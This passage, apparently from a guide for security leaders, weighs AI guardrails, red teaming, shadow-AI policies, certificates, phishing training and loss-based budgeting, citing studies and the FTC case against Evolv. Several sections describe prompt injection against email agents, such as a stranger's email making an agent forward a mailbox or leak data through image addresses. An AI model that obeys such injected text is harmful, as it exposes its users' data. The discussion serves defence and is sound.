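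The evidence that such rules hold up against adaptive attackers is promising but thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each action an agent tries to take against a list of permissions. It cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get round it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But they used one small model and one style of attack. They warn that nearly all published results for such rules come from tests on fixed lists of attacks, the same method that made the 12 defences look good. Nasr and colleagues left out the strictest designs, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, because those designs would have blocked their attacks in most scenarios. Those designs suit fewer tasks. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

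A guardrail is worth a modest price if it rarely raises false alarms and the system could do little harm even without it. A company that buys one for an email agent but still lets the agent email anyone has bought security theatre. The filter will stop crude attacks and everyone will see the log of blocked attempts, but a patient attacker can still steal the emails in the mailbox.

### Red teaming that finds something useful

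Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, studied six red-teaming exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what to publish afterwards. Some testers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and went for whatever was easiest to break. All six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, but no company held back its model as a result.

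Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to security theatre. In every exercise they reviewed, testers found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the researchers objected that companies and regulators pointed to red teaming as reassurance without saying what the testers had looked for. Their review had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

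In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's testers recommend a more practical approach. They first ask what the system could do that would hurt somebody, then work backwards to how an attacker might make it happen. The same model might help with short stories in one product and summarise patients' records in another, and only the second needs a test for leaked medical data.

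They also attack the whole product. In one of their cases, an AI service that processed videos used an outdated piece of ordinary video software, and an attacker could reach Microsoft's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The attack didn't require tricking the AI, so a guardrail on prompts wouldn't have stopped it. The developers fixed the flaw by updating the software and cutting that part of the service off from the network. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, but this one doesn't make the company look good. Langflow and LiteLLM had the same kind of ordinary flaws.

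Bullwinkel and colleagues separate red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers compare several models' scores on the same list of prompts. Benchmarks are good for comparing models but can't find a harm that nobody put on the list. Automation helps red teamers repeat prompts, which matters because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. People still have to decide which failures would be serious. The red teamers aim to make an attack cost more than it would earn, and don't expect to make any system unbreakable.

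Many tests that companies buy fall short of this. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in the model and ignores the people, software and procedures around it. They want red teams to start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the job needs AI at all. A company can't expect that from a two-week test, but their point about follow-up applies to any test. They say red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless somebody records each finding, decides how serious it is, fixes it and checks the fix.

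Suppose an online shop has an agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A test of the model alone might produce a report of 400 inappropriate answers, and the shop could do little with that report except buy a filter. A test of the whole system would start with the worst outcome, money going to a thief. The tester would find out whether an email can trigger a refund, how much one person could take in a night, and whether anybody would notice before morning. If the tester obtained $4,000, the shop could use ordinary software to cap automatic refunds at $50 each and $500 a day in total, then ask the tester to try again.

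A report with no findings needs the same scrutiny. It might mean that the system is well built, or that the tester spent only two days on it and never had an account. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning a test that are also useful for judging its report, including what the testers were trying to find, what access, time and money they had, whether a real attacker would have more, and who is responsible for the fixes.

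### The scanner that would find every weapon

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv Technologies over sales claims about its AI security scanners. People walk through the scanners at the doors of stadiums, hospitals and schools, including more than 800 schools at the time. Evolv said its AI could spot weapons while ignoring harmless things such as keys and laptops, so nobody had to empty their pockets. The lawsuit challenged claims that the scanners would detect all weapons, were more accurate than metal detectors, and would cut labour costs by 70%.

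According to the FTC, an Evolv scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and somebody then used it to stab a student. The school turned up the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later added a setting meant to find more knives, but warned that the scanners would still miss some and that schools might need more staff. It also suggested conveyor belts for harmless items, which made the system similar to the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to replace.

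Evolv also advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). NBC 5 Investigates, a team at a Chicago television station, found that Evolv had published a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page one.

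Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. A trial in the New York subway that year gave a better idea of how the scanners perform in use. EFF, a US digital-rights group that opposes such technology, reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. Only about 4% of scans produced a false alarm, but even if every knife set off an alarm, nine in ten alarms were false. As in the million-prompt example, this was because real threats were rare.

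### What to ask before signing

Evolv's customers could have learned most of this before they paid, and guardrail buyers can too. Most of it falls under five subjects.

A guardrail's testers should be outsiders who know how it works and can change their attacks as they go. The buyer should read the full report and ask who paid the testers, who designed the test, and whether the seller could edit the report. The results should include the attack success rate for a single try and for a stated number of tries, such as 100. They should also include the rate for the same system with the guardrail switched off, because a model that refuses most attacks by itself will make any guardrail look good.

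**False alarms on the buyer's own traffic.** Many filters can run for a month in a mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it, and someone can then read a sample of the flagged prompts to find false alarms. The test needs a lot of traffic, because a filter that raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless prompts could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. The detection rate and the false alarm rate must also come from the same setting. By the FTC's account, Evolv's scanners could miss weapons at one sensitivity and raise false alarms half the time at another, so either figure alone would have misled a school that didn't ask about the setting.

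"Detects all weapons" and "stops prompt injection" are both claims without a threat model. A usable claim for a guardrail would be that it blocks known jailbreaks typed in English by visitors to a public chatbot, but doesn't check attachments or other languages. Schulhoff says people in the industry complain to him about products tested mainly in English. A seller who can name what the product misses has probably looked for its gaps.

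Every filter will miss some attacks, so the buyer needs to know what an attacker could do next. If the attacker could send any file to anybody, the buyer should first spend money on restricting what the system can do. The buyer should also ask whether the filter lets everything through or blocks everything when it stops working. Either can be the right choice, but the buyer should make it in advance.

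Evolv generally tied schools into multi-year contracts. The settlement let some of them cancel, without a refund, but excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. The order doesn't explain the exclusion, but a school that had tried the scanners for a month would find it harder to claim that the advertising had misled it. A pilot therefore protects a buyer only if someone measures the results and the contract lets the buyer cancel if they are bad. A guardrail contract should let the buyer attack the product and cancel if false alarms exceed an agreed rate, and it should require the seller to give notice when it changes the underlying model.

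The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about its products' performance unless it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, by methods their profession accepts. A buyer can ask any seller to sign a promise in those terms. A seller that has done the tests has no reason to refuse, so a refusal suggests that it lacks the evidence.

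## Do AI policies, certificates and staff training reduce risk?

Many companies respond to AI risk by writing a policy, earning a certificate or training their staff, partly because auditors and customers can see that they have done so. These measures can reduce risk, but only by changing what the company's systems allow or what its employees do.

Most AI policies start with shadow AI, the use of tools the company hasn't approved. According to Verizon, the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. That figure includes approved use, because the report counts regular users "authorized or not" (quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP*, 2026), though Verizon's press release treats them all as users of unapproved tools. A better measure of shadow AI is the 67% of users who reached AI services through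 accounts that didn't belong to their company. If that share holds for regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI through an account their employer can't control.

Verizon's figures on what staff submit to AI tools come from data loss prevention software, which inspects what leaves a company's devices. Source code came first by a large margin, followed by images and structured data (Munera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The average company also had unapproved AI extensions in the browsers of more than 15% of its users. Some can collect internal pages as employees read them, so an employee can leak data without pasting anything.

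### What a written ban does

Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Careful employees learn from a ban what isn't allowed, and the company gains grounds to discipline the others, but a ban doesn't physically stop anyone. The same paper cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

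*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked under a total ban on AI. Several admitted using it secretly, three of them on their own laptops. One, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had ignored their AI use. These people had an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because AI helps them keep pace with sighted colleagues. But anyone can use a personal laptop to get around a ban, and doing so moves the company's data to a device the company can't monitor.

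Some evidence suggests that written rules help people understand the risk. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose employers had a policy on AI tools did better on eleven questions about how ChatGPT stores and uses data, although scores were low overall. But this may be because better-informed companies are more likely to write policies. The survey also didn't measure what people pasted into ChatGPT, and because it covered only people who used ChatGPT at work, it included nobody who had obeyed a total ban.

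### Approved tools and technical limits

The best measurements of the shift from personal to company-managed AI accounts come from Netskope, whose software monitors and blocks employees' use of cloud services. Over about a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. In Netskope's later figures for Europe, reported in Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, managed accounts had reached 72% and personal ones had fallen to 43%.

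So staff seem willing to switch when the company gives them a tool. But Netskope had no comparison group, and its customers have already paid for monitoring, so they are probably stricter than most companies. That may be why its 47% is lower than Verizon's 67%.

Some people keep using a personal account even when they have a company one. The share of AI users who switched between the two rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that company tools still lack convenience or features. Most of that rise comes from more people having company accounts. Among people with a company account, about 16% also used a personal one at the start of the year and 15% at the end. In Europe, the share fell from 25% to 21%. Most people with a company account therefore don't use a personal one, but a minority will keep using both unless something prevents them.

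A company can set its devices to reject personal logins to AI services and to check outgoing text for secrets. Half the organisations in Netskope's data had no enforceable data rules for AI apps. Netskope offers only weak evidence for its claim that blocking unwanted apps works well. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 while the average organisation went from using six to using eight, but few organisations would have wanted hundreds of AI apps anyway.

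Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of banning AI tools and providing an approved one with limits. The approved tool is probably the better choice, because it comes with a contract that controls what happens to the data, and it keeps a log of its use. Banning one risky service is reasonable once staff have an alternative. Neither measure controls what employees do on their own phones, so the approved tool has to be good enough that they don't want to use their phones instead.

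### What does shadow AI add to the cost of a breach?

The best-known figures come from IBM, which sells security software. It sponsors and analyses an annual study in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have suffered a data breach. The headline figure in 2025 was $670,000, the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* says that covert use of shadow AI and a lack of governance "are driving up breach costs". However, ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025) reports from the same study that incidents involving shadow AI added only $200,000, so a seller can choose to quote the larger number.

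The 2026 edition of IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report covers breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives the average cost of a breach as $4.99 million. The law firm Baker Donelson reports in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) that shadow AI featured in 43% of incidents, up from 20%, and that these had higher costs, "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million". The $4.63 million appears to be the 2025 cost of shadow AI breaches, so the $760,000 difference would be a rise since 2025, not the gap between breaches with and without shadow AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) also reports that the average cost of shadow AI breaches rose. Within the 2026 figures, shadow AI breaches cost $400,000 more than the overall average.

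That average includes the shadow AI breaches. If they made up 43% of the breaches, the others cost about $4.69 million each, and the gap between the two groups is $700,000.

These figures don't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. US breaches averaged $11.5 million, so a share of US companies six percentage points higher among the shadow AI breaches than in the whole sample would be enough to explain a $400,000 gap. Companies with weak controls may have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches. A breach can also "involve" shadow AI that had little to do with how the attacker got in. Every organisation in the study had been breached, so the study can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely.

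The same problem affects the finding that 68% of organisations with an AI-related incident lacked AI governance policies. It would be evidence that policies reduce risk only if the share were lower among similar companies that had no incident, and IBM didn't study those.

### What a certificate attests

A company that wants outside proof of good governance can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to run its work on AI. Schellman, an audit firm that issues these certificates, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first certifiable standard of its kind. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what the standard requires, but doesn't try to attack the company's systems.

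The owner of the email agent that can write to any address could assess the risk of prompt injection, record it, name someone responsible and formally accept it. The company could then earn its certificate honestly, even though a stranger's email could still make the agent forward the mailbox. A certificate is useful evidence that a supplier has asked what could go wrong, but it can't replace the adaptive tests described in the previous section. It can also cover one product and leave out the one the customer is buying, so the customer should at least ask which systems it covers and which of the standard's controls the company chose to apply.

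Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. Of these, 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27% called their governance programme fully mature. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) calls the respondents "enterprise leaders", which overstates their seniority based on the survey's own description.

The survey measures opinions, and no one audited the respondents. Bansal (2026), Schellman's chief operating officer, says in *AI Governance Programs* that the 47-point gap between the two figures "is where the risk lives". But the two answers don't contradict each other, because a company can meet an audit's minimum requirements without thinking its programme fully mature. *The State of AI*, which criticises the survey's reliance on self-assessment and its sponsor's interest, reports a more informative figure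 from it. Only 57% of the organisations had a formal AI governance policy of any kind, so at least 17% expected to pass an audit without one, although ISO/IEC 42001 requires a written AI policy.

Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* reports that 78% of US executives surveyed by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton lacked strong confidence that they would pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Grant Thornton profits when companies worry about audits.

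### Phishing training at a hospital system

There is better evidence about staff training than about policies or certificates, because researchers have tested training in large experiments. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in California. The organisation randomly divided more than 19,500 employees into five groups and sent each employee a fake phishing email about once a month. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page. Each group had a different version, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for. Employees in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

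Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the untrained group and 12.0% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. An attacker may need only one click, and in a company of 1,000 people these rates would mean about 138 clicks per email without the training and 120 with it.

The choice of email mattered far more. An email about a change to the holiday policy caught 30.8% of recipients, compared with 1.8% for one about an Outlook password. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

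One reason for the small effect is that staff rarely finished the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than people who received one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues think learning may explain part of this difference, but they can't rule out that more careful people are more likely to finish.

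The organisation also required staff to take a standard security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month fell for the emails about as often as those who were overdue for it. This suggests that the course had no benefit that faded with time, but this part of the study had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped.

Two other experiments also suggest that training helps little. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half of the employees who clicked on a test email saw a training page. In total, 801 people in that half clicked at least twice, compared with 647 in the other half. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) gave 12,511 staff of a US financial technology firm a lecture, a lecture with exercises, or no training until after the test. They found no significant effect on clicking or reporting. But the untrained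 group had only 462 people, because compliance rules required most staff to take the training that year. In a group that small, chance alone could shift the click rate by nearly three percentage points, so the study would probably have missed a benefit as small as the hospital's.

### The case for training

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital's annual course, replied in SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, admitting to "a bias". He says the critical studies are limited and never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with training and test emails at least monthly. His objection is partly fair, because the hospital sent monthly test emails but trained everyone only once a year and otherwise trained only the people who clicked.

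KnowBe4 (2026) reports far better results from its own data. Across 42 million test emails to 14.8 million people, it found that the share likely to fall for one drops from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year. (It calls this a 79% fall, but the two figures give 87%.) The release mentions no untrained group for comparison. The hospital's results showed that click rates can vary seventeenfold with the choice of email, so a company that sent emails that were easier to spot as the year went on could see a similar fall even if nobody had learned anything. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests.

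*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of simulated phishing emails and immediate feedback, but acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. Staff leave could be one, since susceptibility fell in the summer, when about a quarter of staff were away in any given week. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those caught, which is a good reason to train them first.

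Grimes's best argument is that no control is perfect, and nobody tells companies to stop patching because they patch imperfectly. A 1.7-point improvement could be worthwhile if the training took little time. But a yearly one-hour course would take about ten working years of staff time in an organisation the size of the hospital system. Ho and colleagues suggest spending first on technical measures that work even after someone has clicked a phishing link, such as hardware keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

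### What this implies for AI-written phishing

None of these experiments tested emails that a model had written for a particular person. Verizon's doubts about AI-written phishing may not apply to such emails, because the hospital's holiday message shows how well a plausible subject can work, and AI makes it easy to find one for each recipient. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails that drew on people's public social media posts as realistic and not very suspicious. Seven of the ten emails they suspected most had weak personal detail, compared with two of the ten they suspected least.

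Advice to look for clumsy wording is therefore becoming less useful. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) found that personal details made people more willing to click and less willing to report. It also found that model-written messages may use a channel or make a request that is unusual for the workplace, so it recommends training people to verify requests and report suspicious ones. It didn't test that training. Both studies asked people what they thought or would do, which is weaker evidence than records of what people actually click.

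Reporting looks like the more promising skill, because one alert employee can protect the rest. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and staff group they tested, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. The training didn't improve this, so a company may gain more from an obvious "report" button and a security team that deletes reported emails from every inbox within minutes than from training.

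### What paperwork can do

A policy can't stop an attack by itself, but it can give each AI system a named owner with the authority to switch it off in an emergency. In a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident (*AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026).

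An AI policy can also require a list of the company's AI systems. Without one, nobody knows whether the company runs Langflow or has to install an urgent update. The list has to include tools that nobody approved, known as shadow AI. *The State of AI Risk Management in 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports a survey of more than 650 security leaders in which 86% claimed a complete inventory of their AI and 59% knew or suspected that they had shadow AI, so at least 45% said both. Underhill notes that such lists often cover only approved tools.

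Requiring staff to report mistakes also helps, if the company doesn't punish honest reports. An engineer who pastes a live password into a chatbot and reports it at once gives the company time to change it. Someone who expects to be sacked will probably keep quiet. In the global survey, most of the 48,000 people kept quiet about using AI at all.

Bansal suggests a quick way to check whether a governance programme is real, which is to ask whether anyone can name a time when it changed a decision, cancelled a feature, forced a model to be retrained or made someone wait. This is a good test even though Bansal has an interest in selling audits, but a slow committee could pass it by making everybody wait for no reason. A stricter method is to find the setting or procedure that carries out each sentence of the policy, then try to break it.

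| Policy sentence | What would carry it out | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must not put customer data into unapproved AI tools | Company devices reject personal AI accounts and stop text that looks like customer records | Log in with a personal account and paste invented records |
| AI agents get only the access they need | The email agent can write only to listed addresses | Tell the agent to email an outside address |
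| Every AI system has an owner | The company disables any AI key whose owner has left or doesn't respond | Pick five keys and phone their owners |
| Staff report AI incidents promptly | A report button reaches someone on duty | Send a test report on a Friday evening and time the reply |

If there is nothing to put in the middle column, the sentence only records an intention. It may still be worth keeping for a while if the policy also specifies who will enforce it and by when. Some rules can't be enforced by a setting. For example, no software on a company laptop can stop an employee from photographing the screen and showing the picture to a chatbot at home. In such cases, the company has to explain the reason for the rule and provide an approved tool that makes the photograph unnecessary.

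## How can a security leader compare controls by the loss they prevent?

Guardrails, permission limits, staff training and audits compete for the same budget, but the people proposing them rarely describe the benefits in the same terms. A guardrail's seller talks about blocked attacks, a training company about click rates, and an auditor about requirements met. Expected annual loss, the yearly frequency of a harmful event multiplied by its cost, gives the security leader one unit for all of them. A control's yearly value follows from it:

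*value of a control = expected annual loss without it − expected annual loss with it − its yearly cost*

A control's cost includes its price, staff time, lost convenience and any new risk it brings, which Schneier's five questions also cover.

### Two controls for one email agent

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's AI agent reads incoming email and can send email to anyone. The security leader expects a thief to steal data through it once every ten years, at a cost of $2 million, so the expected annual loss is $200,000. A vendor offers a guardrail for $150,000 a year that would prevent 30% of the thefts. The company's engineers suggest blocking the agent from emailing outsiders, which would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 80%.

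| Choice | Yearly cost | Loss prevented per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail alone | $150,000 | $60,000 | −$90,000 |
| No email to outsiders | $20,000 | $160,000 | +$140,000 |
| Both | $170,000 | $172,000 | +$2,000 |

The last row could easily mislead a board. Together, the two controls prevent $2,000 more in expected loss than they cost, so a security leader who presented them as a package could get both approved. But the permission change alone has a net benefit of $140,000, and adding the guardrail reduces that by $138,000. Once the agent can't email outsiders, only $40,000 of expected loss remains, and the guardrail prevents 30% of that, or $12,000. Each control's cost has to be weighed against the loss it prevents beyond the controls already in place, and it makes sense to start with whichever prevents the most loss per dollar.

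The guardrail might catch more or less than 30% of the remaining thefts, because those thieves would be getting data out by another route, such as the image addresses used in EchoLeak. Even if it stopped all of them, it would save only $40,000.

A control breaks even when the expected annual loss equals its cost divided by the share of loss it prevents. The guardrail alone breaks even at $500,000 a year, two and a half times the estimated loss. Once the permission change is in place, the guardrail prevents only 6% of the original loss, so it breaks even at $2.5 million. The permission change breaks even at $25,000.

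The $20,000 may be the least reliable figure. Suppose ten salespeople used the agent to write to customers, and each now loses 20 minutes a day. At $60 an hour and 220 working days, that adds $44,000 a year to the cost. The permission change is still the better choice, but its net value falls to $96,000. A company that ignored the lost time would also be surprised when the sales team asked for an exemption.

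### Breaking one guess into smaller ones

Most arguments about such a calculation will concern the frequency estimate, "once in ten years". Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for breaking a guess like that into parts that are easier to estimate. The Open Group, a technology standards consortium, maintains it in two documents. The *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines the parts, and the *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* explains how to estimate them.

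FAIR splits frequency into how often somebody tries and how likely each attempt is to succeed. It calls this probability "vulnerability", which here does not mean a software flaw. If thieves target the email agent four times a year and succeed 2.5% of the time, the company should expect one theft in ten years.

The cost also has two parts. The primary loss comes directly from the event, such as the investigation and the lost work. The secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine or customers' lawsuits, and it has its own probability because people might not react. In the example, the primary loss might be $800,000, with a 40% chance of a further $3 million in secondary loss, for an average total of $2 million.

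Every control has to change at least one of these parts. The Open Group sorts controls by which one they change:

- Avoidance controls keep attackers away from the asset, for example by never passing strangers' emails to the agent.
- Deterrent controls make attackers less likely to try. They work only if attackers know about them.
- Vulnerability controls make attempts fail. The guardrail and the permission change both belong here.
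- Responsive controls reduce the cost afterwards, as a rehearsed incident plan does.

So a seller who promises to "cut AI risk by 60%" can be asked which part falls by 60%, and whose data shows it.

FAIR expresses each estimate as a range that the estimator is 90% sure contains the true figure. Someone who knows little about Shakespeare might guess that he wrote for 10 to 30 years and finished one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. That range is wide but contains the true number, and looking up his age at death would narrow it.

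People tend to make their ranges too narrow, so the standard includes a check from the measurement specialist Douglas Hubbard. The estimator imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One pays if the true figure falls inside the range, and the other is a spin of a wheel that wins 90% of the time. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

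Software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value at random from each range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average loss and the chance of losing more than any given amount, such as a 10% chance of losing more than $1 million in a year.

Splitting the frequency of a loss into parts is worthwhile only where better data exists for the parts than for the whole. A company that has recorded its lost laptops for years can use that count. Almost no company has a count of thefts through AI agents, but a company can test how often attacks on its own agent succeed, so splitting the frequency helps.

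The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, offers *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. The playbook's author works for Safe Security, the company that co-wrote the withdrawn ransomware paper, so the method deserves more trust than any figures that come with it. The institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* describes a difficulty that anyone using FAIR on a chatbot will face in deciding what counts as the loss when the chatbot writes something undesirable. FAIR counts only losses that somebody notices and that cost money. If nobody doing the analysis can describe how a rude answer would cost the company money, that is a reason to spend little on preventing one.

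### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. In their notation, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that an attack happens. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the net benefit is:

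[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Each additional dollar spent on security prevents less loss than the one before, so the company should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For the two broad families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The reason is easiest to see in the second family, where every extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever loss remains. If the first dollar prevents *x* dollars of loss, the best amount to spend is ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss. When *x* is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. When *x* is 2, it should spend about 35%, and when *x* is 10, about 23%. The share is highest at *x* = *e*, about 2.72, where it is 1/*e*, or about 37%. It falls on either side of that point because a weaker control prevents too little loss to justify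 more spending, while a stronger one removes most of the loss with less money.

For the email agent, 37% of the expected loss is about $74,000. The permission change costs far less than this, and the guardrail costs twice this amount. A security leader using the rule would therefore have rejected the guardrail without needing to know how well it works.

Gordon and Loeb's rule that a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security can exclude worthwhile controls. It assumes that a company can spend any amount, with no fixed costs, but sellers quote a price for a whole product. If a company expects to lose $200,000 to thefts, a $100,000 control that stops 90% of them would save $180,000 and be worth buying, although it costs half the expected loss.

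The rule can fail even under the original assumptions. In a 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but for which the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, about how smoothly the curve bends, it could approach 100%. His curves start from risks that a company can remove almost entirely for a fixed sum. If the loss falls in nearly a straight line to zero, each dollar keeps paying for itself until almost no loss remains.

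*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, reports that mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other curves, but that it doesn't always hold outside their assumptions. In the guide's example, a fictional appliance maker decides for each of its databases whether another $1 million of protection would prevent more than $1 million of loss. The guide has to assume how effective each million is, and says there is no established procedure for finding out.

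Nobody seems to know which curve real companies face. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses one study that used data on email viruses to compare Gordon and Loeb's two families of curves. Willemson judges the support for the better-fitting family "rather remote". There is even less evidence about which curve fits AI controls.

So the rule is useful mainly as a reminder that a company that spends more than about a third of an expected loss on preventing it should ask for unusually good evidence that the control works.

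The most exposed information also isn't always the best place to spend in the model, under one family of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. In one of Gordon and Loeb's numerical examples, protection was worth buying only when an attack's chance of success was between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there was little to gain, and above it improvement cost too much. An email agent that strangers can easily instruct may be above that range. The model holds the size of the loss fixed, but a company can reduce it by letting the agent read less.

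### What happened to companies that had the control

The percentages in these calculations should come from companies that have faced real attackers. Insurers hold some of the best data because they pay when a control fails. The Geneva Association's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026) points out that an insurer gains from reducing all of a customer's losses, whereas a vendor might offer a warranty on its own product.

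The broadest review, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), covers 128 measured effects from 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven by academics, that linked security measures to actual incidents or losses. Two measures consistently did best. The most effective was reducing the attack surface, the parts of a company's systems that an attacker can reach, for example by closing unneeded connections. The second was installing security updates quickly.

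One of the 18 studies, by the broker Marsh, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims.

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off unneeded features and tightening settings) | 5.58 |
| Restricting administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | 2.23 |
| Staff security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
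| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication came last of the 11 controls that Marsh tested, but a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that a company loses much of the benefit when it rolls the control out unevenly, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026) describes attackers getting round the control through accounts that still accept codes by text message or older ways of logging in, while the company believes it is protected. The control is still a high priority, but covering every account is worth much more than ticking "yes" on the questionnaire.

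Companies with backups were no less likely to pay a ransom than companies without them, but companies that could recover their systems paid in 65% of cases, compared with 84% for those that could not. A backup that nobody has ever restored may therefore prevent very little loss.

Putting Marsh's ratios straight into the formula would be a mistake. The ratio of 5.58 would imply that hardening prevents 82% of claims, but companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well. Another study in the review found that companies with multi-factor authentication paid ransoms less often. Multi-factor authentication does not help a company recover, so it was probably a sign of a well-run security team. Woods and Böhme likewise warn in *SoK* that simple statistics on security and harm produce spurious results.

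Caution is also needed because researchers study what they can easily measure, usually whatever is visible from the internet, and companies seldom publish evidence that their own products don't work. The companies' bias makes the ranking more believable, though, because the top-ranked controls are routine tasks that an IT department can do with free public guidance. Woods and Seymour compare this to health companies' studies recommending "fresh air, exercise and a balanced diet".

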